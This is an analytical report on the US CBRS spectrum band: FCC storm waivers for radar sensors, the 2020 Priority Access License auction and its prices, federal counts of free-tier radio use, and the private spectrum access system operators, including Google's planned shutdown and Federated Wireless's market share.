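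Even two days can be too slow. Bertha was forecast to make landfall on the night of July 21, but the order is dated July 23, so the default formally remained in force for at least a day after the expected landfall. Any zone whose sensors failed in that time should have activated, unless staff had given informal permission. The order still describes the landfall as expected, and the FCC's Sinlaku order (2026) has the same oddity. The bureau seems to have relied on the forecasts in the requests without asking what had happened since. For Lowell, it decided on the day of the request, a Friday, but did not release the order until the following Tuesday, a day after the expected landfall.

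The orders contain no comments from the Navy or NTIA, though both may well have agreed to the waivers in private. In 2024 the FCC described regular contact among its own staff, NTIA, the Defense Department and the companies that run the SASs and sensors, and it exempted talks about day-to-day oversight from its rulemaking's disclosure requirements. So an outsider can't tell whether the Navy approves each waiver, is only told about it, or has given standing consent.

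The companies that apply for waivers also run the sensors that fail. Automatic activation reduces service to their own customers, which gives a company like Federated a good reason to pay for generators, fuel and a second data link. Granting a waiver in every storm weakens that reason. The federal rule on sensors does not specifically mention backup power, and the storm waivers require evidence of repairs only from a company that wants an extension.

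The FCC was stricter with the National Football League. Its coaches use the free tier to talk to one another during games, and a waiver lets them continue if a stadium loses its internet connection and the base stations can't reach a SAS. In return, the league had to arrange backup internet service and file detailed reports. The FCC could ask the sensor companies for something similar, such as proof of backup power before each hurricane season.

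The FCC could also write the storm exception into its rules, so that a declared emergency and a confirmed outage would suspend the default immediately, without the delay between landfall and an order. In 2024 it asked whether to offer general, time-limited relief when a SAS fails or base stations lose contact with one, but its questions about the sensors were mainly about approvals and competition. Case-by-case waivers have an advantage for the Navy, because the companies have to ask each time and the permission lapses unless they ask again.

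The 21 orders provide less evidence for a permanent exception than their number would suggest. The bureau cites its earlier waivers only as precedents. The four 2026 orders in the table do not mention how often sensors failed under a waiver, whether any agency used its power to demand activation, or whether a radar suffered interference. Federated's restoration notices to the FCC and the Navy could partly show how often sensors failed, but the conditions do not require the company to report how many base stations stayed on the air because of the waiver.

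## Selling the middle tier at auction in 2020

The FCC sold the Priority Access Licenses in the summer of 2020. Per unit of capacity, buyers paid less than a third of what bidders paid a year later for the frequencies just below. The reasons for that gap matter to any scheme that sells a middle tier, because its buyers have to yield to the tier above and compete with a free alternative below.

### What a license includes

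A PAL lasts ten years, after which the holder may apply to renew it. If a company holds several PALs in a county, the SAS assigns it adjacent channels where possible, because a wider continuous block carries data faster.

Inside the −96 dBm contour that protects a holder's base station, the eCFR limits the combined signal from other CBRS users on the channel to −80 dBm, measured 1.5 meters above the ground, about where a person holds a phone. That limit is 16 dB above the contour level, or about 40 times the power, so permitted interference could overpower the holder's own signal at the contour's edge. The limit guarantees a usable link only closer to the base station. Actual interference may be much lower, and licensees can agree on a different limit and report it to the SAS.

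GAA users may transmit on the channel outside the contour as long as their combined signal inside the contour stays within the limit. The holder may also lease the channel outside the contour, but since anyone can use it there for free, a lessee would be paying for protection from interference.

A holder must also show "substantial service" by the end of the license's first ten years, or it loses the license and can never regain it. A mobile operator passes by covering half the county's population. An operator of fixed links between two points needs four links in a county of up to 134,000 people, and one link for every 33,500 people, rounded up, in a larger county. In Los Angeles County, that means covering 4.9 million people or building 294 links. The Technology Policy Institute gives the deadline as 2030, but the FCC issued the first licenses in March 2021, which would make it 2031. Until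 then, the only penalty for leaving a channel idle is use-or-share.

### Longer terms and larger areas

The FCC originally planned a much weaker license. In 2013 it proposed one-year terms without renewal, according to *Evaluating the CBRS Experiment* (Berry, Hazlett and colleagues, 2023). The 2015 rules set three-year terms, with a chance to secure six years in the first sale, and still ruled out renewal. CTIA, the carriers' trade association, asked for five-year terms with an expectation of renewal, but the FCC kept the three-year term in 2016.

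Carriers wanted longer licenses because a company could spend years putting small cells on streetlights, then lose its priority just as it finished the network. It could keep transmitting as a GAA user, but it could no longer promise its customers the same service.

T-Mobile complained mainly about the borders where neighboring licensees would have to coordinate. It estimated that census-tract licenses would have 1,465,038 miles of boundary nationwide, compared with 536,857 miles for counties and 221,956 miles for Partial Economic Areas, the roughly 400 regions that the FCC uses for many mobile licenses.

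Opponents of the change wanted to keep the areas small enough for local bidders. They also argued that automatic renewal would turn a temporary license into an expensive, permanent one, leaving new users no later sale to buy in. The R Street Institute (2018), a think tank that favors free markets, supported changes that would encourage investment in PALs but wanted ample spectrum left for the free tier.

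The switch to county licenses in 2018 reduced the number of licenses from more than 500,000 to 22,631. T-Mobile's estimates imply that it also cut the total length of the borders between license areas by 63 percent, and that Partial Economic Areas would have cut it by 85 percent.

### Who bought the licenses

Bidding in Auction 105 ran for 76 rounds, from July 23 to August 25, 2020. The 228 winning bidders won 20,625 licenses for $4.59 billion, or $4.54 billion after discounts, according to the FCC announcement reprinted in Pipeline's *FCC Releases Winners of First Mid-Band 5G Auction* (2020). RCR Wireless News' *PALs auction wraps up, raises more than $4.58 billion* (2020) reported that all seven PALs sold in each of 2,543 counties. The FCC kept the 2,006 unsold licenses, and GAA users may use those channels.

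The money came from far fewer companies than the number of winners suggests. The totals in the FCC's *Auction 105 Bidder Summary* (2020) show that five bidders supplied 86 percent of it:

| Bidder | Winning bids | Licenses | Counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | $1,894 million | 557 | 157 |
| Wetterhorn Wireless (Dish Network) | $913 million | 5,492 | 3,128 |
| Spectrum Wireless Holdings (Charter) | $464 million | 210 | 106 |
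| XF Wireless Investment (Comcast) | $459 million | 830 | 306 |
| Cox Communications | $213 million | 470 | 173 |

Verizon bought an average of 3.5 licenses per county, close to the limit of four, and paid about $3.4 million for each. Dish bought one or two licenses in almost every county. T-Mobile, which had pushed hardest for larger areas, won only eight licenses, and AT&T won none. T-Mobile needed them less by then because it had acquired Sprint in April, including its large holdings at 2.5 GHz.

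The other 223 winners bought 13,066 licenses for an average of about $49,000 each. They included electric utilities, oil companies, universities and the tractor maker Deere. Southern California Edison, a utility, spent $119 million on 20 licenses, while Texas A&M University bought one for $39,000. The FCC gave small businesses discounts of 15 or 25 percent and rural providers 15 percent. The Benton Institute's *FCC Announces First Priority Access Licenses Grants in 3.5 GHz Band* reported that more than 70 percent of the first companies to receive licenses had used one of these discounts, which cost the government only $42 million in total.

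So the county licenses did attract small buyers, as the FCC had predicted, but mostly where counties were cheap.

### The price of a channel

Licenses differ in bandwidth and in how many people live in the area, so the industry divides the price by both. The result is the price per MHz per person, usually written $/MHz-pop:

price per MHz per person = license price ÷ (MHz × population)

Los Angeles County had 9,818,605 residents by the count used in the auction, and one 10 MHz license there cost $52,071,881, according to 5Gradar's *FCC ‘Auction 105’ for 5G mid-band spectrum in the US raises $4.6bn*. That is 53 cents per MHz per resident, compared with a national average of 21.7 cents.

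Price per MHz per resident is not very informative for sparsely populated places. Loving County, Texas, had the highest in the country, at $141.46, but a license there cost about $116,000 because the county has 82 residents. Berry and colleagues noted that prices in very small counties varied widely and may have depended on local industries.

The move from census tracts to counties made licenses too expensive for some small users. A census tract has around 4,000 residents. At the Los Angeles rate, a license for one tract would have cost about $21,000, which a hospital or factory might have paid, but the smallest license available there covered the whole county and cost $52 million. A real auction of tracts would have produced different prices, especially with three-year terms. A hospital can still lease part of a county if a licensee agrees.

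### Why the neighboring bands cost more

The FCC sold two nearby bands over the next year and a half. The C-band sale covered frequencies just above CBRS that satellite companies had agreed to leave, and the 3.45 GHz sale covered military frequencies just below CBRS.

| Band | Bidding | Amount offered | License area | Gross proceeds | Price per MHz per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRS (PALs) | July to August 2020 | 70 MHz | County | $4.6 billion | 22 cents |
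| C-band | December 2020 to February 2021 | 280 MHz | Partial Economic Area | $81.2 billion | About 95 cents |
| 3.45 GHz | Late 2021 | 100 MHz | Partial Economic Area | Over $21.8 billion | 73–74 cents |

The C-band proceeds are from the FCC's *Auction 107* page. The 3.45 GHz proceeds, which cover only the main phase of bidding, are from TelecomLead's *FCC first phase of spectrum auction 110*. Berry and colleagues give a higher C-band price, $1.095, apparently because they included about $13 billion that winners also had to pay the satellite companies. In *High economic cost resulting from tiered access to shared spectrum* (2023), GSMA, the mobile operators' international association, treated the fourfold price difference between C-band and CBRS as the cost of restricting a valuable band. But CBRS had several restrictions, and not all of them necessarily lowered the price.

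The most obvious possible explanation is interruption by radar. In an earlier model by Berry and others, a channel available half the time is worth less to a carrier than an always-available channel half as wide. The loss is smaller for a carrier with plenty of other spectrum to move its traffic to. If bidders had worried about interruptions, they should have paid less near the DPAs. Berry and colleagues checked this in 3,107 counties, allowing for population and the local C-band price, and found no clear discount. Among the 311 counties with at least 200,000 people, licenses in those within 200 km of a DPA sold for about 6 cents less, a difference that could easily be chance. Licenses in those 300 to 400 km away sold for 33 cents more. Distance from a radar zone can hardly add that much value, so this result probably reflects something else about those counties.

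San Diego, a major Navy port, supports the same conclusion. Its licenses sold for about 69 cents, compared with 47 in Phoenix and 39 in Dallas, according to 5Gradar. *Updates to the 3 GHz Band* (2021), a slide deck from the Wireless Innovation Forum, listed several Defense Department restrictions on the 3.45 GHz band, which still sold for more than three times as much as the PALs. Bidders for PALs may have expected radars to interrupt them only rarely. They had no public record of how often each DPA was active, and a county's distance from one doesn't show that.

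The power limit is a more likely explanation. Thayer and Wong wrote in an opinion article, *The FCC’s $40 Billion Question*, that systems in the neighboring bands can transmit with hundreds of times more power. Low power matters less in cities, where carriers already place base stations close together to add capacity, than in the countryside, where they have to build many more to cover the same area. The prices fit this pattern, averaging more than 50 cents in counties with over about 220,000 people and around 10 cents in smaller ones. During the bidding, the analyst Sasha Javid, quoted in Fierce Wireless' *CBRS auction surpasses $1B threshold*, said that $3 billion would be a great outcome for licenses with strict power limits and incumbents to share with.

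However, rural spectrum is usually cheaper at any power. If that were the whole explanation, areas with cheap C-band licenses should also have had cheap PALs, but the two prices were essentially uncorrelated across all counties (−0.012), and the correlation was only 0.32 even in the large counties. This supports the power explanation only weakly, because C-band licenses covered whole regions and Berry and colleagues had to give every county in a region the same C-band price.

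The free tier could produce the same pattern. Because people can use the band for free without a PAL, a PAL buyer pays for protection from other users, whereas the buyer of an exclusive license pays for access. Protection is worth little in a rural county where the free channels are likely to stay empty, and a lot in a crowded city. In the summer of 2020, the free tier had been in full commercial service for only about seven months, and nobody had yet operated a PAL. Bidders had to guess how crowded the free channels would become and how well the SASs would keep GAA users out of PAL holders' contours.

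Paroma Sanyal, an economist at the consulting firm Brattle, puts more weight on this uncertainty. According to the Technology Policy Institute's summary of its 2026 panel, her earlier research attributed the gap less to sharing itself than to doubts about the interference rules and about how PAL and GAA users would affect each other. The summary doesn't include her estimates, so it is unclear how much of the gap she would assign to each. If she is right, clearer rules and a few years of experience should raise the price of a PAL, but they would not remove any discount caused by the free tier's existence.

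### What the auction could not separate

Every PAL had the same power limit, shared the band with the same free tier and had to yield to incumbents. So comparing counties within the auction can show where these conditions mattered more, but not how much the price would have risen without one of them.

Comparing auctions doesn't show how much any one license condition affected prices, because too much changed at once. Entner, in *Lessons from spectrum auctions*, attributed the fourfold C-band premium to exclusive use and larger license areas, but C-band also allowed more power and offered four times as much bandwidth. The C-band auction opened less than four months after the PAL auction closed, so carriers may have saved their money for it, and spectrum prices in general seem to have risen by the time of the 3.45 GHz sale. Prices for similar frequencies can also vary widely for local reasons.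 Canada's 3.5 GHz licenses, for example, sold for $1.83 per MHz per person in 2021. To isolate the effect of one condition, the FCC would have to sell comparable licenses at about the same time with only that condition changed.

Even a perfect comparison would measure only what the licenses were worth to their buyers. GAA users paid nothing at auction, so the proceeds don't reflect what the free tier is worth to them. Brattle's *Principles of Spectrum Sharing* argues against judging shared bands by auction revenue for this reason. Charter, which spent $464 million on PALs, helped pay for that report, and GSMA's members likewise have an interest in exclusive licenses. The proceeds also leave out the money saved by not moving the Navy's radars. Berry and colleagues noted in 2023 that neither the CTIA report criticizing CBRS nor the studies favoring it had estimated that saving.

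## Who used the free tier, and how much

Unlike the middle tier, the free tier has no auction price, so arguments about its value depend on how many people use it and for what. In July 2024, about seven in ten radios in the band used only free channels. By October 2025, there were slightly fewer of these radios and many more that used both free and licensed channels.

### How NTIA counted the radios

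In March 2021, NTIA asked the companies that run the SASs for quarterly operating data. The companies already kept a common record of each CBSD and its grants, called the full activity dump, which the SASs exchange daily. To keep operators anonymous, NTIA's research laboratory wrote a script for the companies to run on this record. The script added up the CBSDs and grants in each census block, the smallest unit of census geography, and NTIA worked from those totals. The totals don't show who operates each CBSD, and they round bandwidth up, so a CBSD with permission for 5 MHz counts as having a whole 10 MHz channel.

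NTIA's *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data* (2024) reports that the number of active radios (CBSDs) rose from 129,782 in April 2021 to 400,403 in July 2024. Growth slowed from 95,692 new radios in 2022 to 78,058 in 2023, and later nearly stopped. *CBRS By the Numbers* (Muller 2025), a slide deck by the head of the SAS company RED Technologies, reports 409,939 radios in September 2024 and 423,016 a year later, an increase of 3 percent.

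The net increase was small despite a lot of turnover. Over that year, one proprietary radio technology lost about 28,000 radios and another gained about 53,000. Muller lists both as technologies for fixed wireless, which is home or business internet delivered by radio to an antenna on the building. The most likely explanation is that providers were replacing older equipment.

On July 1, 2024, 67.5 percent of the radios were rural, meaning outside the Census Bureau's urban areas, down from 80 percent in 2021. At least one channel was in use in 82.7 percent of counties, and all fifteen were in use in 41 percent. A channel counts as in use if a SAS has authorized a station to transmit on it, whether or not the station does, so NTIA's *County Data* describes the channel figures as maximum usage. One authorized radio is enough for a county to be included in the 82.7 percent.

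### Two measures of free use

A CBSD can hold PAL and GAA grants at the same time, so there are two ways to measure the free tier. One is the share of radios with at least one GAA grant, and the other is the share with GAA grants only. NTIA's *CBSD Statistics* has the numbers for both through July 2024, and Muller's slides continue them:

| Date | Active CBSDs | At least one GAA grant | GAA grants only | At least one PAL grant |
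|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2022 | 191,341 | 92.6% | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| January 1, 2023 | 287,033 | 93.4% | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| July 1, 2024 | 400,403 | 94.9% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| September 30, 2025 | 423,016 | 96.0% | 65.0% | 35.0% |

The two free-tier measures moved in opposite directions because PAL holders kept adding free channels. Of the 114,682 radios with a PAL grant in July 2024, 82.2 percent also had a GAA grant. PAL holders use the free channels to get more bandwidth. In Muller's count, radios with both kinds of grant averaged 67 MHz, compared with 26 MHz for radios with PAL grants alone.

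In October 2026 the think tank New America published *The Indispensable Spectrum* (2026), a study of the free tier. Neenan (2026) reported its main figure in *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says*. In July 2026, 96.3 percent of radios used the free tier, up 1.4 percentage points from 94.9 percent in the government's 2024 count. The 71.4 percent from 2024 isn't comparable because it covers only radios that used free channels exclusively. That share had fallen to 65 percent by September 2025, and the number of such radios had fallen from 285,721 to about 275,000. Some operators may have shut stations down, and some PAL holders may have added licensed channels to stations that had been using free ones, but the totals don't separate the two.

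If the FCC closed the free tier, a station with both kinds of grant would lose capacity but stay on the air, while one with only GAA grants would have to stop transmitting. So 96.3 percent is a fair measure of how widely operators use free channels, and 65 percent is closer to the share of stations that couldn't operate without them.

### Growth near the radars

In 2023, operators added 46,583 radios in counties where military radar can interrupt service and 31,482 in other counties. NTIA counted a county as affected if any part of it lay in a DPA neighborhood, using the larger neighborhoods that applied before CBRS 2.0. NTIA noted that fixed exclusion zones would have excluded all 198,864 radios that were in the affected counties in July 2024.

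This is good evidence that the risk of interruption didn't keep operators away, but the 2023 gap makes it look stronger than it is. Affected counties gained slightly more radios in 2022 (47,913) than in 2023. The gap opened because growth in the other counties dropped by a third. Affected counties also have about 70 percent of the population (232 million people) but had just under half of the radios.

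County totals also give little information about service close to a base. *Exploring the Utilization of CBRS Spectrum through Crowdsourced Measurements*, by Garcia-Cabeza, Frias and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Chakraborty and Rao set up two CBRS devices near Navy installations in San Diego. For more than half of the experiment, the devices had no active permission to transmit. Chakraborty and Rao published in 2024, before the looser protection took effect.

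### A rural provider, a factory, a school district and Verizon

About 60 percent of the radios in Muller's count provide fixed wireless service. A rural provider typically puts a radio on a tower and an antenna on each customer's house. The rules limit phones and similar devices to 0.2 watts, which is too little for a long link, so the house antenna often transmits at higher power and must register as a CBSD. A provider with one tower radio and 40 customers could therefore be counted as 41 radios. Consistent with this, Muller found that about half of the higher-power CBSDs are no more than 6 meters above the ground, closer to the height of a roof than a tower.

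These providers told Broadband Breakfast that such networks serve hundreds of thousands of households (*CBRS Could Be Key to Scaling Fixed Wireless Broadband*, 2026). Senators Lujan of New Mexico and Fischer of Nebraska (2026) wrote to the FCC that companies in their states had won federal broadband subsidies and committed to serve thousands of rural locations with networks that depend on CBRS. If a provider uses free channels to meet such a commitment, its neighbors may lawfully interfere with the service.

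BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, uses CBRS for a private network, according to Neenan. A factory is a comparatively easy place to share a channel because the owner controls the site, the base stations are close to the machines they serve, and the walls weaken outside signals. An industry coalition that campaigns to keep the band's current rules estimated in a 2026 report, summarized by Telecompetitor, that private CBRS networks had cut manufacturing downtime by nearly a third. Some manufacturers also want protection from interference, and Deere bought PALs at the auction.

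A Technology Policy Institute panel in February 2026 heard about a small Texas school district that runs its own 5G network. A county-wide PAL is far more than a few campuses need, and leasing part of one is rare. Muller counted only 145 PAL leases in the country. Community Networks' *CBRS Spectrum* reports that municipalities have mostly used the free tier because winning a license can cost too much.

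Verizon, the biggest spender in the CBRS auction, also appears to be one of the largest users of the free tier. Garcia-Cabeza and colleagues studied measurements that ordinary phones collected between August and December 2024, and identified cells from the codes each phone recorded. They labeled a cell as licensed if its operator had won a PAL in that county and as free otherwise. They found few CBRS cells belonging to the national carriers until they searched for secondary cells, which a phone adds to its main connection for extra speed. That search found about 64,000, 99 percent of them from one carrier, evidently Verizon. More than 39,000 of the carriers' secondary cells were in counties where the operator had won no license, 1,262 counties in all.

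By contrast, almost all of the cable companies' detected cells, 2,863 of 2,913, were in counties where they held licenses. The cells were in only 20 counties, though Comcast alone had bought licenses in 306.

The phone data are strong evidence about mobile carriers but very weak evidence about other users. Garcia-Cabeza and colleagues found only seven cells belonging to fixed wireless providers, though those providers operate most of the radios in the band. A phone at home usually connects to Wi-Fi and doesn't record the radio link behind it, and phones can't detect the proprietary technologies. The method probably also missed factory networks that have no connection to the internet.

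### Sharing without protection

GAA users have no protection from one another, but section 96.35 of the rules, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires operators of higher-power CBSDs to make every effort to cooperate in choosing and using frequencies to minimize interference. SASs seldom limit a GAA station's power. In Muller's data, 97 percent of the higher-power GAA grants were within 1 decibel of the power the operator requested.

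Most of the protection therefore comes from distance and antennas. A house antenna might be 1 kilometer from its own provider's tower and 4 kilometers from a rival's tower transmitting on the same channel at the same power. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the rival's signal arrives 16 times weaker. If the antenna also points away from the rival's tower and picks up a hundredth as much from that direction, the rival's signal is 1,600 times weaker and the link works well. If the rival builds a tower 1 kilometer from the house, in the same direction as the provider's, the two signals arrive at equal strength and the link fails. The provider then has to change channels or persuade the rival to.

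Changing channels works as long as there are empty ones nearby. CommLawBlog's *CBRS The Path Ahead* (2018) warned before the band opened that free users would face less spectrum, less access or more interference where demand exceeded supply. It advised against relying on GAA alone for service that can't tolerate interruption, but described excessive demand as unlikely in the most rural areas.

Free users are not spread evenly across the band. Muller found that the top five channels, above 3650 MHz, account for nearly half of all GAA channel use. The channel from 3660 to 3670 MHz has three times as many GAA grants as the one from 3610 to 3620. The top channels lie above the PALs and most shipborne radar, and many fixed wireless providers were there before CBRS existed. But they are also closest to the C-band, where carriers transmit at much higher power. Rochman and colleagues, as summarized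 by Garcia-Cabeza and colleagues, found that CBRS connections became faster and more responsive when operators moved them further from the C-band. A free user near the coast may have to choose between lower channels shared with radar and upper channels close to the C-band carriers.

### What a count of radios leaves out

Cable companies and wireless providers have cited NTIA's numbers as proof of success. The cable association NCTA said they confirmed that sharing in the band was "thriving". The carriers' association, CTIA (2023), had sent NTIA a long rebuttal after the first edition of the study.

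Its best argument is that a grant only permits a station to transmit. Garcia-Cabeza and colleagues, who don't have the carriers' kind of stake in the dispute, agree that SASs don't observe whether a station uses its grant. CTIA added that, to discourage competitors, operators might collect grants they don't need. This argument is less convincing for the free tier, because a GAA grant doesn't stop a SAS from giving a neighbor the same channel. At most, a newcomer might avoid a channel that looked busy.

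CTIA also argued that one radio in a county doesn't mean the county has service. The FCC had made a similar point about its broadband maps in 2019, when it stopped treating a whole census block as served whenever a provider could reach part of it. NTIA concedes in its 2024 edition that device counts can't be used to analyze coverage or efficiency. It argues only that a lack of radios would have been a sign of trouble, which is reasonable.

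Some of the radios were converted from older systems. Fixed wireless providers already used 3650 to 3700 MHz under older licenses, which listed 83,102 base stations, not counting most customer antennas. The providers had to convert to CBRS by January 2023 or stop transmitting. CTIA estimated that perhaps half of the CBSDs at the time were converted equipment. The estimate is plausible for early 2023, but conversions can't explain much of the later growth. Radios using technologies other than 4G and 5G, the group where CTIA placed most of the converted equipment, increased from about 150,000 in January 2023 to 211,000 in July 2024, after the deadline.

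CTIA went further and treated the large number of radios as a sign of waste. It cited an estimate that covering a rural area at low power can require seven times as many stations. It also compared rural counties that have more than 100 CBSDs per 10,000 people with a national average of 12.6 cell sites. The second comparison is misleading, because a CBSD may be an antenna on a customer's roof, and a carrier doesn't count its customers' phones as cell sites. Supporters make the same mistake in CBRS's favor. Lujan and Fischer compare the growth of CBRS with the wireless industry's nearly 250,000 large cell sites, and *Securing US Leadership in Spectrum Sharing* (2025), a slide deck from the industry group OnGo Alliance, uses the 420,000 radios to show how disruptive moving the band's users would be.

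CTIA cited the carriers' own tests in Atlanta, Kansas City and Phoenix, published in January 2022, in which the most intensive CBRS use took up less than 5 percent of the spectrum citywide. But nearly 80 percent of CBRS radios were in rural areas at that time, so three large cities were a poor sample of the band.

Supporters object that the usual measures of success suit carriers better than small users. Mary Claire York of NCTA said in Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Advisor Wants More Study on CBRS Usage* (2026) that success would look different from a carrier putting up a large tower, and she pointed to rural and Tribal areas that had no service until small operators used CBRS. A network inside a factory covers no residents, so it would score zero on population coverage, one of the FCC's standard tests for licensees, however much the plant relied on it. Tom Power, a former general counsel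 of CTIA, replied on the same panel that most CBRS deployments offer ordinary fixed wireless and mobile broadband, which don't depend on the CBRS framework. He is right about what most deployments offer, but a rural provider that couldn't buy an exclusive license may have had no other suitable spectrum.

### The data that would help, and who has them

At the panel, Power and the economist Paroma Sanyal disagreed about the band's value, but both wanted measurements of how much spectrum stations occupy by time, frequency and place. NTIA measured federal systems this way in 2016, combining their bandwidth, the area they covered and the time they spent transmitting into one estimate of use. CTIA asked NTIA to do the same for CBRS.

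The SAS administrators know each station's position and authorized power, and with a terrain model they could map where its signal should reach. Federated Wireless had advertised a coverage map of this kind, and Power asked the administrators to release theirs. NTIA could collect coverage data without breaching confidentiality by giving the administrators another script and taking only county totals, as it did for the device counts. The maps would still show only predicted signals, not whether a station was busy.

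To measure use of the free tier, someone has to monitor the band or ask the operators, who know how much traffic their networks carry. The federal sensors that Sanders and Schumann describe monitor the band only along two stretches of coast and at one inland control site. Power suggested drive tests, which would help most with outdoor networks in towns and least with networks inside a factory or on a remote farm.

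Arpan Sura, an adviser to the FCC's chairman, asked the panelists which benchmarks the agency should use by 2030 to judge whether operators had used the band properly. None had a definite answer. Occupancy data would show idle channels and counties where no one uses the band, but the FCC would still have to decide how to weigh a school district's network against a carrier's extra capacity in a city.

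## The private companies that run the access systems

A few private companies own the station records that both sides of that dispute want. Every operator in the band has to pay one of them, even on the free tier. In June 2026 Federated Wireless said it had about 83 percent of the market. In the same week Google announced that it would close its SAS, which will leave five administrators.

### How the FCC approves an administrator

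A company sends the FCC a proposal describing how its system will follow the rules. If the FCC conditionally approves the proposal, the company tests the system in a laboratory and then in a limited 30-day commercial service. The FCC, NTIA and the Department of War review the results.

Nokia took four years and seven months to get from conditional to full approval, according to the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology Approve Spectrum Access* (2025). NTIA's laboratory finished testing the system in December 2022, but the FCC didn't clear the field trial until July 2024. Nokia caused some of the delay by amending its trial plan ten months after filing it and waiting eight months after clearance to announce the start of the trial. It also asked the FCC to keep its laboratory report, trial plan and trial results confidential. RED Technologies had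 made the same request for its test report and trial results, so outsiders have to trust the agencies' reading of the evidence.

Certification lasts five years, and the FCC can revoke it at any time if the company breaks the rules. An administrator that wants to substantially change its system must show that the new version still complies, and may have to go through more tests. To renew, it certifies its compliance at least two weeks before the term ends. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology Announce Certification Renewal* (2026) extended Key Bridge's term to March 2031. The conditions include telling agency staff about ownership changes in advance, and none of them concerns market share.

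In March 2026, the FCC counted eight approvals and six systems still operating. The two missing from the current lists are Amdocs and CommScope, which the Benton Institute's *FCC Authorizes Full Commercial Deployment In 3.5 GHz Band* named among the first four.

| Administrator | Full approval | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CommScope | January 2020 | No longer operating |
| Federated Wireless | January 2020 | Operating |
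| Google | January 2020 | Closing on June 10, 2027 |
| Sony | January 2020 | Operating |
| Amdocs | 2020 | No longer operating its own SAS; works with RED |
| Key Bridge | March 2021 | Operating |
| RED Technologies | September 2023 | Operating |
| Nokia | December 2025 | Operating |

Under the rules in the eCFR, an administrator must serve the whole country and assign frequencies without discrimination. It must keep its records of commercial use for at least five years and give the FCC any of them on demand. Anyone may ask it how much spectrum is available in an area and how wide the largest continuous block is.

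The FCC sets no price for the service. Fees must be "reasonable", and the agency reviews them only if someone asks. A limit that depends on complaints works best when customers can compare several sellers' prices. Telecompetitor's *CBRS Wireless Will Create a New Category of Expense for Carriers* predicted in early 2020 that fees would bring the administrators recurring revenue.

### How rival systems reach the same answer

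The −80 dBm limit inside a PAL holder's contour, like the limit that protects radars, applies to the combined signal from all companies' stations. If two SASs each admitted stations up to that limit without knowing about the other's, the total would be −77 dBm, twice the permitted power. The rules therefore require the SASs to draw the same contours and to share the information they need to coordinate.

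The companies also have to cooperate on where to put the licensed channels. Suppose two PAL holders' stations are far enough apart to share a channel, and a free user's station lies between them. The free user loses one channel if both holders are on channel 3, but two if their SASs have put them on channels 3 and 7.

The SASs exchange the full activity dump for these purposes. According to an earlier edition of Muller's slides, the dump gives each station's position, height, equipment model and antenna details, and each grant's frequencies, expiry time, and the power the operator requested and received. On October 15, 2024, it covered more than 400,000 stations and about 1.16 million grants. Muller's company, RED, can analyze the entire band even though it is one of Federated's smaller competitors.

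But the dump omits some of what an administrator knows. Muller's list has no field for the customer's contact details, and it shows whether a station can measure interference but not what it measured. Outsiders see much less. The FCC at first required administrators to publish registration records with the operators' identities hidden, but in 2018 it limited publication to totals for an area. In 2024 the FCC asked whether to restore the original rule, and confirmed that NTIA and the Defense Department may see the individual records.

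Outages can also begin during the daily joint calculation. On April 9, 2026, Cambium Networks, which makes CBRS equipment, reported that stations using Google's SAS had lost their grants during the calculation window. They could not get new ones, so they stopped transmitting. The outage lasted about three hours, according to IsDown's *CBRS* (2026), a page that relays companies' status reports. During the outage, Cambium was waiting for Google to explain why the grants had ended.

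### Google's exit

Google stopped accepting new SAS customers on June 10, 2026, and will shut the service down on June 10, 2027. Existing customers keep their service at the same rates until then. Google attributed the decision to a regular review of its products. *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management* (Neenan, 2026) quoted Michael Calabrese of New America, who had worked with Google on the original proposal for the band. He was sure Google had known from the start that running a SAS "would not be very profitable", especially with several companies competing.

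The steps in Google Cloud's *Spectrum Access System (SAS) retirement* are simple to list:

1. Choose another administrator that the FCC has authorized.
2. Export the network's data and device settings from Google's portal.
3. Register the stations with the new SAS and obtain grants from it.
4. Check that Google's SAS no longer lists the stations.

The work in the third step depends on how many registrations a customer has. A rural provider may have to move registrations for its towers and for each subscriber's house antenna. About 96 percent of stations were in the higher power class in October 2024, and the new SAS needs the antenna details of those stations to calculate interference. An error in the export could reduce the customer's permitted power, make it lose a channel, or lead the new SAS to underestimate the interference its station causes.

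A PAL holder that changes SAS administrators keeps its license, because the FCC issued it and the SAS only enforces it. But near the coast, the change may interrupt service even when the paperwork is in order. A new grant below 3650 MHz may start on the move list, so a radar that appears before the next daily calculation could force the station off its channel. Operators who switch in stages can keep part of a network on established grants while the rest is exposed to this risk.

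Customers who miss the deadline will probably lose service quickly, because even stations far from the radar zones need a SAS to renew their permission within 24 hours. The last stations on Google's system should therefore stop transmitting by June 11, 2027, unless they have switched to another SAS.

Federated warned on December 3, 2026, that a surge of late requests to switch could disrupt home broadband, private company networks and industrial sites, as Neenan reported in *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (2026). Federated wants these customers, so the warning is also advertising. But its point about timing is sound, since five companies will have to check and register whatever arrives in the final weeks.

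The federal rules contain a smoother way to close a SAS. An administrator that does not continue at the end of its term must transfer its records, and the internet addresses that stations use to reach it, to another approved company for a reasonable price. Stations could then, in principle, contact the successor without being reconfigured. But the rule refers to the end of a term, and Google, certified in January 2020, is leaving partway through its second. Google's plan lets each customer choose a new administrator, which takes more work but doesn't give a single successor the whole customer list. Section 96.63, which sets out administrators' duties, has no minimum notice period, so the twelve months' notice was Google's choice.

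### Federated's share of the band

The Benton Institute's *FCC Approve Spectrum Access System Administrator Key Bridge Wireless* recorded that the FCC's acting chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, welcomed "six competitive" administrators when the agency approved Key Bridge in March 2021. There were also six in early 2026, but by then one of them, Federated, handled most of the band's stations. Federated reported handling 75 percent of devices in September 2025. In June 2026 its chief executive, Iyad Tarazi, put the figure at 397,034 devices, or approximately 83 percent.

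These numbers don't quite match the industry's count. If 397,034 devices are 83 percent of the devices in the band, the total is about 478,000. A report that the OnGo Alliance and other supporters of CBRS released the same week found just over 442,000, which would put Federated's share at 90 percent. The two counts may come from different dates or use different definitions of an active device.

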